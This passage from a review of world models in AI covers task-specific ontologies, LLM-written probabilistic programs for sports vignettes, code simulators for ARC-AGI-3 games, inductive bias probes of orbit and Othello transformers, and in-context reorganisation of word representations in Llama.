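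The result for hidden states holds even if the agent can see nothing. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually reach the hook and try to grab the key as often as the goal requires, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. Its only important decision is the first one, for which it needs to know the odds.

This result depends on the goals referring to the true states, which the robot may be unable to tell apart. If the goals referred to what the robot observes and every state looked the same, an optimal robot would not need to know the transition probabilities. The result might also fail if the robot were penalized for taking too long, because moving at random would no longer be good enough.

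### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem takes the states as given, so it cannot show which variables the agent uses. One robot might represent the corridor by position, key and lamp for every goal. Another might use a different description for each goal, such as how many actions it needs to finish, and arrive at the same odds. If the two robots always made the same choices, the observer would recover the same table of probabilities from both.

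The procedure can also recover an agent's mistaken beliefs. If the observer assumes that the agent is competent according to the agent's own model of the world, rather than in reality, the observer can use the same questions to recover that model. But the answers are still expressed in terms of the observer's states.

Richens and colleagues hope to use extracted models to check the safety of an agent's plans. Their method does not need access to the agent's activations, which is an advantage for some purposes. A probe might need retraining if the agent or its surroundings change, whereas an observer can ask the new agent the same questions.

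The method assumes that the agent can pursue goals stated in the observer's terms. A robot with its own variables needs some way to connect a goal such as "holding the key with the lamp off" to those variables, and that connection could differ for every goal. The observer can fill in the whole table without learning what the connection is.

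## Systems that write a new model for each question

MuZero learns its variables during training and then applies the same network to every position. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that instead writes a short program for each question. The program contains only the variables that seem relevant, and the system runs it to get an answer. Wong and colleagues call this design a Model Synthesis Architecture and propose that human minds work in much the same way.

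Almost anything a person knows might matter to a question. Someone guessing how a basketball game will go without the star player may draw on what they know about injuries, the other team or the rules. Psychologists have predicted many human judgments well with probabilistic models, but they built each model by hand for one kind of question, and it can't handle a factor its builders left out. In Ho and colleagues' theory, people use small models tailored to a task, but the theory doesn't explain how they find a good one. Wong and colleagues suggest that people assemble a model using what they have learned, especially from language, about which things tend to go together.

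### Two approximations

Suppose someone has a problem τ and wants the answer A. If they used everything they know, K, they would work out P(A | τ, K), the probability of each answer given the problem and all their knowledge. This is usually far too much work, and most of it would be wasted. Wong and colleagues propose that people pick out a relevant part of their knowledge, K′, and turn it into a small model, M:

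P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | M)

Either approximation can fail. In a tug-of-war match, for example, the first fails if K′ omits one athlete's injury, and the second fails if K′ includes the injury but M represents it as an advantage.

Ideally, the reasoner would compare many models and choose the one that best balances the accuracy of its answers against the effort of computing them. This trade-off is close to the value of representation in the maze experiments. Ho and colleagues could test each construal in the real maze, but a person facing a new question has nothing comparable to test a model against. Wong and colleagues' system instead relies on a language model to identify which variables look relevant.

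### One match, step by step

In one vignette, Kay beats Avery in the first match of a tug-of-war tournament but pulls a shoulder muscle, which limits how hard Kay can pull from then on. The questions are about how strong the athletes are, how hard they tried in particular matches, and who would win a new match. The language model Llama-3.1-70B does all the writing and receives worked examples about other sports before each stage.

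The system first parses each sentence, which here means translating it into code. The sentence about Kay becomes a requirement that, in match 1, Kay pulled a shoulder muscle and beat Avery. At this point "pulled a shoulder muscle" and "beat" are only names, which a later stage has to define.

Next, the language model retrieves background knowledge by writing it down in English. For this vignette, it wrote that strength differs between athletes, that stronger athletes probably try harder, and that muscle injuries are rare and weaken an athlete in later matches. It also lists each variable with the variables it depends on, which gives a dependency graph:

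| Variable | Depends on |
|---|---|
| Strength | nothing |
| Effort in a match | strength |
| Shoulder injury in a match | nothing |
| Shoulder injury in any earlier match | shoulder injury in each match |
| Athlete's pull in a match | strength, effort, earlier injury |
| Team's pull in a match | its athletes' pull |
| Which team wins | both teams' pull |

The system produces eight versions of the background and graph, and keeps the one that the language model scores highest.

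The system then turns that version into a probabilistic program, which makes random choices so that each run plays out one possible tournament. In this program, an athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a shoulder muscle in any match, and an injured athlete has 70% of their usual strength. The program multiplies the athlete's strength in that match by their effort to get how hard they pull. The system accepts any program that runs and returns answers.

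The last step is inference by rejection sampling. The system runs the program many times, discards every run that contradicts the vignette, and takes its answers from the remaining runs.

In a simplified version, suppose effort never varies and each athlete's strength is 40, 60 or 80 with equal probability. That makes nine combinations, and Kay wins the first match in three of them. The system keeps those three and works out what would happen in a rematch with Kay injured:

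| Kay's strength | Avery's strength | Kay's pull when injured | Winner of the rematch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 42 | Kay |
| 80 | 40 | 56 | Kay |
| 80 | 60 | 56 | Avery |

Kay therefore has a two-thirds chance of winning the rematch, and would have been certain to win without the injury. Kay wins the first match in a third of runs and gets injured in 5% of them, so only one run in 60 has both the win and the injury. Collecting 500 usable runs would take about 30,000 attempts. Sampling was slow enough that Wong and colleagues used only 500 samples on vignettes with unexpected details like this one, instead of the 1,000 they used elsewhere.

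The published program seems to handle the injury incorrectly. According to the background, an injury counts only after the match in which it happens. But the program checks for it with a function named "any_previous_time_inclusive", which suggests that the current match counts too. In the simplified version, Kay would then have won the first match at 70% strength. This rules out the third row, because 56 does not beat 60, so Kay is certain to win the rematch.

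### Comparing the programs with people

Wong and colleagues wrote vignettes about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, which combines skiing and shooting. Each vignette came with eight questions. Judges answered each question by clicking five times on a scale, so they could spread out their clicks if they were unsure.

| Experiment | Judges | Vignettes | What the judges read about the sport |
|---|---|---|---|
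| 1 | 78 | 18 | A full explanation of what determines the results |
| 2 | 80 | 18 | A short description naming the main factors |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | A short description, plus a detail that someone else had made up |

Another 20 people supplied the details for the third experiment. They acted as sports commentators and wrote something that would change their own prediction about an upcoming match, for example that an athlete had just had an energy drink or was new to the sport.

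The researchers compared the judges' answers with answers from the system, from models they had built by hand for each sport, and from Llama-3.1-70B alone, which answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. As a benchmark, they repeatedly split the judges into two random halves and measured how well the halves agreed.

In all three experiments, the correlation between the system's average answers and the judges' was generally within the range found between the two halves. The spread of the system's answers was about as close to the judges' as the judges' answers were to each other. The hand-built models fitted about as well in the first two experiments. The third had no hand-built model, because a model written in advance would have no variable for an energy drink. Llama alone was usually further from the judges. It did about as well as the system on biathlon but worse on canoe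 racing, and fell furthest behind in the third experiment.

Llama tended to give too much weight to flukes. In one canoe vignette, an athlete's teams kept losing to another athlete's, apart from one surprising win. The judges mostly rated the first athlete as weaker than average, but Llama rated that athlete as particularly strong and predicted a win next time. A program with a variable for effort can explain the surprising win by the stronger athlete not trying, which may be why the system made this mistake less often.

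The third experiment was less open-ended than it sounds. Wong and colleagues chose nine of 81 comments, all about a single athlete, and left out general remarks such as that it was raining. The system's programs could not handle a comment that an athlete was fast until rolling an ankle in match 4, so the researchers supplied functions for the order of events. They report that the system could often recombine elements from its examples but struggled to invent new ones. It did add a variable for an energy drink, but energy drinks had surely appeared in Llama's training data.

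The system's simulated participants were also too similar to each other. People's answers about canoe racing changed noticeably between the full explanation and the short description, while the system's answers hardly changed. People's answers presumably changed because they had their own ideas about how effort affects a race.

These fits are weak evidence that people build small models. If both approximations hold, someone who could reason with everything they know would give nearly the same answers as someone with a small model, so a fit to people's answers doesn't show which way they reason. The best argument for small models here is that the full calculation would be too large to carry out. Gaps that only a small model predicts, like the maze participants' poor memory for obstacles that didn't matter, would be more direct evidence.

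Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. Wong and colleagues expected stronger models both to answer better on their own and to write better programs, so the gap between the two methods could have grown or shrunk since. A later study, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), applied a related method to wrong answers on ARC, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids. A language model edited a correct program for each puzzle until the program reproduced a person's mistake or, on larger grids, came within two squares of it. This produced 8,246 different working programs from 93,855 attempts. The language model saw each mistake before writing the program, so these programs explain answers after the fact, whereas Wong and colleagues' system had to predict them.

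### Simulators written in code

A program can also serve as a world model for an agent that has to act. WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis published in 2024, has a language model write Python code for the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an unfamiliar environment. The agent plans with this code and revises it when it conflicts with what happened. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that planning then only requires running the code, with no further calls to the language model.

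The corridor robot's world takes a table of 60 rows to describe, but a program could cover it with one rule for each of the five actions. Suppose the rule for unlocking awards a point whenever the robot is at the door with the key, but the lock works only when the lamp is on. The robot will eventually try the lock with the lamp off and score nothing. Replaying the recorded history through the program will show that the rule predicted a point there, and the language model can add the lamp to the rule.

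Other systems vary this method. PoE-World (2025), by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues, combines many small programs by multiplying their predictions, much as a construal multiplies separate cause-effect relations. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a tree search to guide the language model as it writes and debugs the program. *Code World Model* (2026) reviews work by Aidan Curtis and colleagues, who used probabilistic programs for worlds that the agent sees only in part. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the common advantage of these approaches is that they move the world model out of the neural network and into something that people can inspect and rerun.

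### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. At each step, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and a set of legal actions. The player has to work out which squares make up an object, what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions used on each level with a human baseline, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. The best AI model scored 0.51% at launch, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

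Their own system, Schema, chooses an ontology as an explicit step. A language model first decides which objects, variables and relations to track, then writes a program for how they change, tests it against past observations and plans with it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 98.98% on the 25 public games. Any game that scored below 80 with Opus got a second attempt with Fable, and the better score counted, which raised the overall result.

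When an agent that writes a simulator scores highly, the simulator may not be the reason. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reported that such an agent, using GPT-5.5, fully solved 15 of the public games and scored 58.12%. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) then compared four versions of a similar agent. The first had to keep a description of the game in ordinary text. The second also had to maintain a simulator in code. The third was regularly prompted to simplify the simulator, for example by removing distinctions that the evidence did not require. The fourth also had to check that its simulator reproduced every recorded screen exactly, and was given ready-made tools for doing so.

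| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Simulator | Simulator, simplified | Simulator, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not tested | not tested | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not tested | not tested | 98.8 |

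Requiring a simulator raised the score in only one of the four settings where Rodionov tested it alone. The version with checks scored highest in every comparison, but used roughly two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version. Each agent played each game only once per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels with only a text description, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. It could still write throwaway scripts, so code may have helped. The games were also public before OpenAI released the model, so they may have been in its training data.

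An agent with a simulator can still start with the wrong idea. In a batch of games that Rodionov discarded after a computer restarted, an agent with a simulator and checks spent 1,008 actions on a level where the human baseline was 61 actions. Rodionov also cites an ARC Prize analysis of 160 earlier attempts, which found agents applying an unsuitable abstraction from a game they already knew.

### What the top scorers wrote down

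ARC Prize also keeps a semi-private set of games for official scores. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these games with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In the standard setup, the model can carry selected notes forward. Astra made up a shorthand for each game's objects, positions and rules. In one game, it recorded the lengths of coloured mechanisms and planned to extend colour 8 to length 3, then retract colour 10 to length 2. Few tasks outside that game could use a variable like "the length of the colour-8 mechanism". This is some of the best evidence that a general-purpose system can construct variables for a task, although we cannot tell from the notes alone how the network represents those variables.

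In the adapted setup, Astra also keeps its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize cannot see that reasoning, so the public record doesn't establish whether the 99.9% run relied on an explicit model. In separate runs where Astra could execute code, it did write one. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for navigation, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against the screen.

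Keeping the private reasoning seems to help a great deal. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already reported a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from keeping this reasoning and summarising old context instead of cutting it off. Astra's visible notes may therefore have left out much of what the model needed. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed the notes as a vindication of symbolic world models but complained that outsiders know little about how the system works.

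The latest version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports. That run also used an adapted setup.

ARC Prize also runs a contest for systems that work offline on limited hardware, which Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. That entry's agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, so their working model of each game was at least partly explicit.

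### Reading a written model

A written model makes some mistakes easy to find. When a commentator in the sports experiments described Quinn as a newcomer to canoe racing, one program defined an inexperienced racer as someone with low strength who makes little effort. Anyone who reads that line can see that the model can't represent a strong newcomer. Finding a similar mistake in MuZero's hidden states would require a probe and a good guess about what to look for.

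Comparing many such models is harder because their variables differ. Given a sentence about Kay sleeping badly and barely staying awake during a race, one simulated participant wrote a variable for sleep and another for staying awake. A second participant wrote only a variable for lack of sleep. A person looking for one human concept across thousands of programs would have to match up the variables as well as read them.

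It also matters whether the system acts on what it wrote. In Wong and colleagues' system, the answer comes from running the program, so the program is the model in use. An ARC-AGI-3 agent, by contrast, can write a simulator and then ignore it. Rodionov instructed the agents to use their planners and checks, but the software running the games did not enforce this. One could test whether an agent relies on its simulator by changing a rule in the file and seeing whether the agent's moves change, as in activation patching.

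The program does not show how the language model decided what to put in it. In Wong and colleagues' system, the same network proposes the eight backgrounds and scores them. If all eight leave out the effect of Kay's injury, the later stages are unlikely to restore it. In the simplified match, Kay would then win the rematch in every surviving run, and further runs would give the same wrong answer.

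An agent playing a game has a better chance of noticing an omission, because the game keeps producing new observations. Rodionov's checks compare each predicted screen with the real one, square by square. The agent can override a detail it can't explain, but the checker then issues a warning that a variable, object or rule might be missing. These checks catch an omission only once it has made a visible difference. For example, if the lamp in the corridor has been on every time the robot tried the door, a program that leaves the lamp out of its unlocking rule will pass the checks.

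## A transformer trained on planetary orbits

A system can predict accurately without having learned the rule behind what it predicts. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns the law behind the orbits it predicts.

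Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give a simple case in which accurate predictions don't show which law a model has learned. An object circling at distance 1 could be held there by gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, or by a spring-like force, which strengthens with distance. If both forces have strength 1 at that distance, the orbits are identical, and even an endless recording would not be enough to distinguish the two laws. But if the object is released from rest at distance 2, gravity pulls with a strength of 1/4 and the spring with a strength of 2. Finding out which law the model has learned therefore requires testing it on a new kind of problem.

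### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues do this by adapting the model to new tasks. A learner that has seen only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is the kind of guess it tends to make. If a model has learned that the world consists of certain states, its guesses should depend only on those states.

The researchers first postulate a set of states. They label each state 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the model on a few labelled inputs (that is, train it a little further), and record its predictions for other inputs. After repeating this with many random labellings, they calculate two scores:

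R-IB = how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction

D-IB = 1 − how often two inputs in different states get the same prediction

R stands for respecting the states and D for distinguishing them. One of their test worlds is a corridor much like the robot's, in which an agent starts at the left end and steps left, steps right or stays put. Suppose the label is 1 for the middle and 0 for the right end, and the model sees labels for only the first and last of these four histories:

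| History | Position | Label shown | Prediction from position | Prediction from last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | middle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| right, stay | middle | none | 1 | 0 |
| right, right | right end | none | 0 | 1 |
| right, right, stay | right end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that predicts from position and one that predicts from the last move both fit the two examples, but only the first treats equal positions alike. Averaged over all four ways to label two positions, the position model has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5. That D-IB is perfect here because random labels give the two positions the same label half the time. The last-move model scores 0.5 and 0.25. A model that always gives the same answer would score 1 and 0, so a high R-IB means little without a high D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that a perfect model gets 1 on both.

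Unlike a linear probe, this test does not depend on how the network stores the state. But the researcher has to postulate the right states, because a model that uses a different, equally coherent set could score badly.

### Five laws of force

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, turned each bin into a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

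In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these vary continuously, the researchers used a version of the probe that compares the model's predictions with those of an oracle that receives the true state. After being fine-tuned on 100 small datasets, the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

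They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force on a planet, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits some data, to describe its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned these formulas:

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
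| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five equations leave out distance, so under them, doubling a planet's distance from its sun would not change the force, which should fall to a quarter. When the search used an oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

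The comparison is not quite even, because the oracle received the masses. The transformer could not have inferred a planet's mass from positions, since that mass hardly affects the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion. The search still returned the wrong law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), so missing information about masses does not explain the whole failure.

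Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the five formulas are weak evidence for that. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, so the network would make the same prediction for a planet whichever sample the planet was in. More likely, no short formula fits the predictions well, so the search finds a different poor fit each time. This still counts heavily against the network having learned Newton's law.

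### Enough of the board to know the legal moves

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs. Researchers had already trained transformers on lists of moves alone. They found that probes could read the board from the activations and that editing the activations changed the predicted moves. The usual view, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), is that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But probe scores need a baseline, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with how well one can guess the board from which player moved on each square, ignoring flips.

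Vafa and colleagues trained their own transformer on 20 million Othello games, and its top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time. Taking the board as the state, they fine-tuned the transformer and scored it 0.70 for respecting states and 0.62 for distinguishing them. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so learning the game had not made the network more likely to generalise by board.

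To find out what such networks use instead, the researchers fine-tuned one to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They then compared pairs of different boards that share the same legal moves with pairs that do not. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for the first kind and 0.63 for the second, and all four other types of network they tried also had a lower D-IB for the first kind. The networks therefore seem partly to group boards by their legal moves. This state abstraction suits the training task but would not be enough for a whole game. Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones after the next move, so the network has to go back to the earlier moves or keep track of more of the board.

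Vafa and colleagues connect their results to 2024 work that described networks trained on Othello and arithmetic as "bags of heuristics". On this view, a network combines many rules that each work in limited circumstances, with no single coherent model behind them.

The paper's tables also contain some evidence on the other side. The researchers fine-tuned the networks on three new questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The transformer trained on Othello answered that question correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one, so something it had learned from the game was clearly useful for new questions about the board.

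Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better probe scores do better on these questions. They combine the two scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and give the ratio's correlations with accuracy without a sign. When recalculated from the published tables, the correlations are negative. One untrained network scored 0.23 on R-IB and 0.99 on D-IB, so its ratio is about 23, while no other network's exceeds 5. It did worst on two of the three questions. These figures therefore do not show that the probe predicts success on new tasks.

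### Smooth coordinates and a short memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit transformer failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. One problem is that the tokens for the 7,000 bins carry no information about distance before training, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the released model's token representations and recovered the bins' positions with an R² of only 0.86. In those representations, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. If the network doesn't represent distances accurately, it has little chance of learning how force depends on them.

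In smaller experiments with one-dimensional waves, they found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of different tokens and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2.

Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem, but when the network predicts many steps ahead from its own predictions, small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every dataset size they tried.

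The network still did not learn Newton's law until they also limited how many past positions it could see. In Newtonian mechanics, two are enough:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moves from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2. Without a force, it would repeat that step and reach (1.02, 0.20). Gravity pulling it towards the sun at (0, 0) with an acceleration of 1 shifts this position 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 to the left, to (0.98, 0.20), which is where a circular orbit would take it. A network that sees only two positions therefore needs something equivalent to the force to predict the next one, while a network that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

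Liu and colleagues looked for both kinds of variable with linear probes:

| Positions the network can see | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer memory also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ellipse fitting being less sensitive to noise. Someone who trained networks only for accurate prediction would therefore have chosen Kepler's variables over Newton's.

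This is good evidence that simple design choices affect which variables a network learns. It does not show that the network would use Newton's law on a new task. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe, and their linear probes show only that the information is present. All their planets also orbit a fixed sun with the same gravity, so the network never had to infer a mass.

### A patchwork is not a task-specific ontology

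Kepler's ellipses are an ontology suited to one task. They describe every planet by the same few variables, such as the length, width and orientation of its orbit, which are enough to continue any orbit. A network that fitted ellipses might still do badly on a probe that assumes Newtonian states. A patchwork of heuristics lacks the unity of Kepler's description even within one task, because it applies different rules to different clusters of cases.

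The possibilities lead to different expectations:

| What the system has | New cases of a familiar task | A new task in the same world |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed ontology | Good | Good, once the system knows what the task requires |
| A task-specific ontology | Good | Good if the system can select or construct what it needs, poor if training fixed its variables |
| A patchwork of heuristics | Good near the training examples, unreliable elsewhere | Poor unless the old rules happen to help |

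Failure on a new task therefore cannot show whether a model has a patchwork or an ontology that training has fixed. A better test keeps the task the same and uses cases unlike those in training. The orbit transformer did very well on solar systems it had not seen, but the researchers had generated them in the same way as the training data. The theorem on general agents suggests that it would be harder for a patchwork to stay competent as the range of goals widened.

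In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) give an example of a network whose internal differences follow the task. They trained single transformers on two versions of Othello at once. In one version, only the outermost two discs in a trapped line flip, so the same moves can produce a different board. A probe trained on one version could edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as that version's own probe. The network also computed a separate signal on the squares where the two sets of rules disagreed. Of the probability it gave to moves legal in only one version, 48% normally went to moves legal in standard Othello. Chawla and colleagues could raise that share to 68% or lower it to 1% by steering the parts of the network that carry this signal.

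A third version, which deletes trapped discs, differs much more from the standard game. When a list of moves was legal in both, probes in the middle of the network recovered the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the other board with only 67%. In effect, the network had selected the standard board early, and its representation of the other had degraded. These networks are small and each handles only two games, but they show that a transformer can share most of an ontology between tasks and change the part that needs to differ.

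This does not contradict the poor Othello scores from Vafa and colleagues. They measured how a network generalises after fine-tuning on 100 examples, while Chawla and colleagues measured what it represents and uses when playing the games it was trained on. A network could represent the board and still not use that representation to generalise from so few examples.

### Evidence from larger models

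Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, then asked it to fill in the rest without telling it that the numbers were forces. The results were mostly poor, although the training data of all three models surely included Newton's law. Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *NewtPhys*, found a similar weakness in 56 models that handle images and text, nearly all open-weight. The models did reasonably well on commonsense tasks but struggled with Newtonian physics.

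*Agentic Large Language Models* describes what language models learn from human writing as closer to "a collection of partly inconsistent sketches" than to a full map. It adds that they can learn a coherent model where the data are dense enough.

The best models have since improved quickly at working out unfamiliar worlds. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, called one of their common failures "True Local Effect, False World Model", which sounds much like a patchwork. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Heuristics left over from training could hardly achieve the later scores on games without instructions, unless the models could also combine them to fit each new game. For Marcus, the key open question is how robustly Astra can build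 symbolic world models.

Results are more mixed in tests with altered laws of physics. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, had models experiment in 22 simulated worlds and then submit an explanation and a program that predicts motion. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed only 36% of the worlds within five attempts, while Opus 4.7 passed 50%. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and adjust its numbers instead of reconsidering it. Both models did worst in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles.

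Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, hid altered versions of published scientific formulas in simulators. A model gets half marks for finding the published formula without the alteration, and full marks for the complete altered formula. GPT-6 averaged 72.5%, up from 58.3% for GPT-5.5, so it often found at least some of the new structure.

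Models do much worse when nobody tells them to look for a law. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put twelve models in simulated rooms containing balls and boxes, and altered one physical law in each room. GPT-6 Astra found the law in 16.7% of runs, and the other eleven never did. When the researchers told Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%.

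Astra's usual problem was stopping too soon. The evidence supported 97.6% of its reports, but most of them fell short of the full law. In one room, it established that the red balls it had tested attract each other, but not how the attraction depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls. Like a heuristic, such a rule works for the cases already tested but may fail elsewhere.

In another room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours or each was flipping between red and blue. Astra made two red balls collide, and both stayed red, which ruled out flipping. Yang and colleagues had not told it that colour mattered, so it had to work that out itself and then find one rule that covered both kinds of collision.

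## Language models that rearrange concepts to fit the prompt

The Othello networks learned both versions of their game during training. A prompt can also introduce new relations between familiar things after training has ended, and a language model then has to handle them through its activations alone. Several research groups have examined models' activations to see whether familiar words take on new relations to each other.

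### Words on an invented grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They then took a random walk between neighbouring squares and listed the word on each square they reached. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, received only this list and had to continue it with a word from a square next to the last word's square.

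The researchers averaged the model's activations for each word over the last 50 tokens. These averages have thousands of dimensions, so the researchers plotted them along the first two principal components, the two directions in which the averages varied most. As the walk grew longer, the 16 points came to form the grid. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, but by layer 26 of 32 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

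To measure this, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over neighbouring pairs of words

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i. Suppose apple, car, bird and water form a ring in that order, and their averages lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If the words go round the square in the same order, all four pairs of ring neighbours are 1 apart and the energy is 4. If car and bird swap places, two of those pairs lie across a diagonal, where the squared distance is 2, and the energy is 6. The energy would also be low if the model represented every word identically, but the plots show that it doesn't.

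The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. In a preliminary test, they moved one word's activation along the first two principal components to where a second word lay. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the second word 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the move.

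The days of the week were harder to rearrange. Earlier work had found that language models represent them as a ring in calendar order. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a new ring, in scrambled order, and showed the model pairs of new neighbours. The first two principal components still showed the normal week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Even so, the model learned to predict the new neighbours well.

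### Copying as a simpler explanation

A model can do this task without a map. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the list, the model can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. This prediction is always valid because every step of the walk is between neighbours. Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that Llama does this. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and an induction circuit combines two kinds of them. Previous-token heads add information about each token to the one after it, and induction heads use that information to find what followed the current word last time.

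Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut Llama's accuracy on the grid from about 0.90 to 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to 0.30. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. The grid remained in the activations without the induction heads, but not without the previous-token heads.

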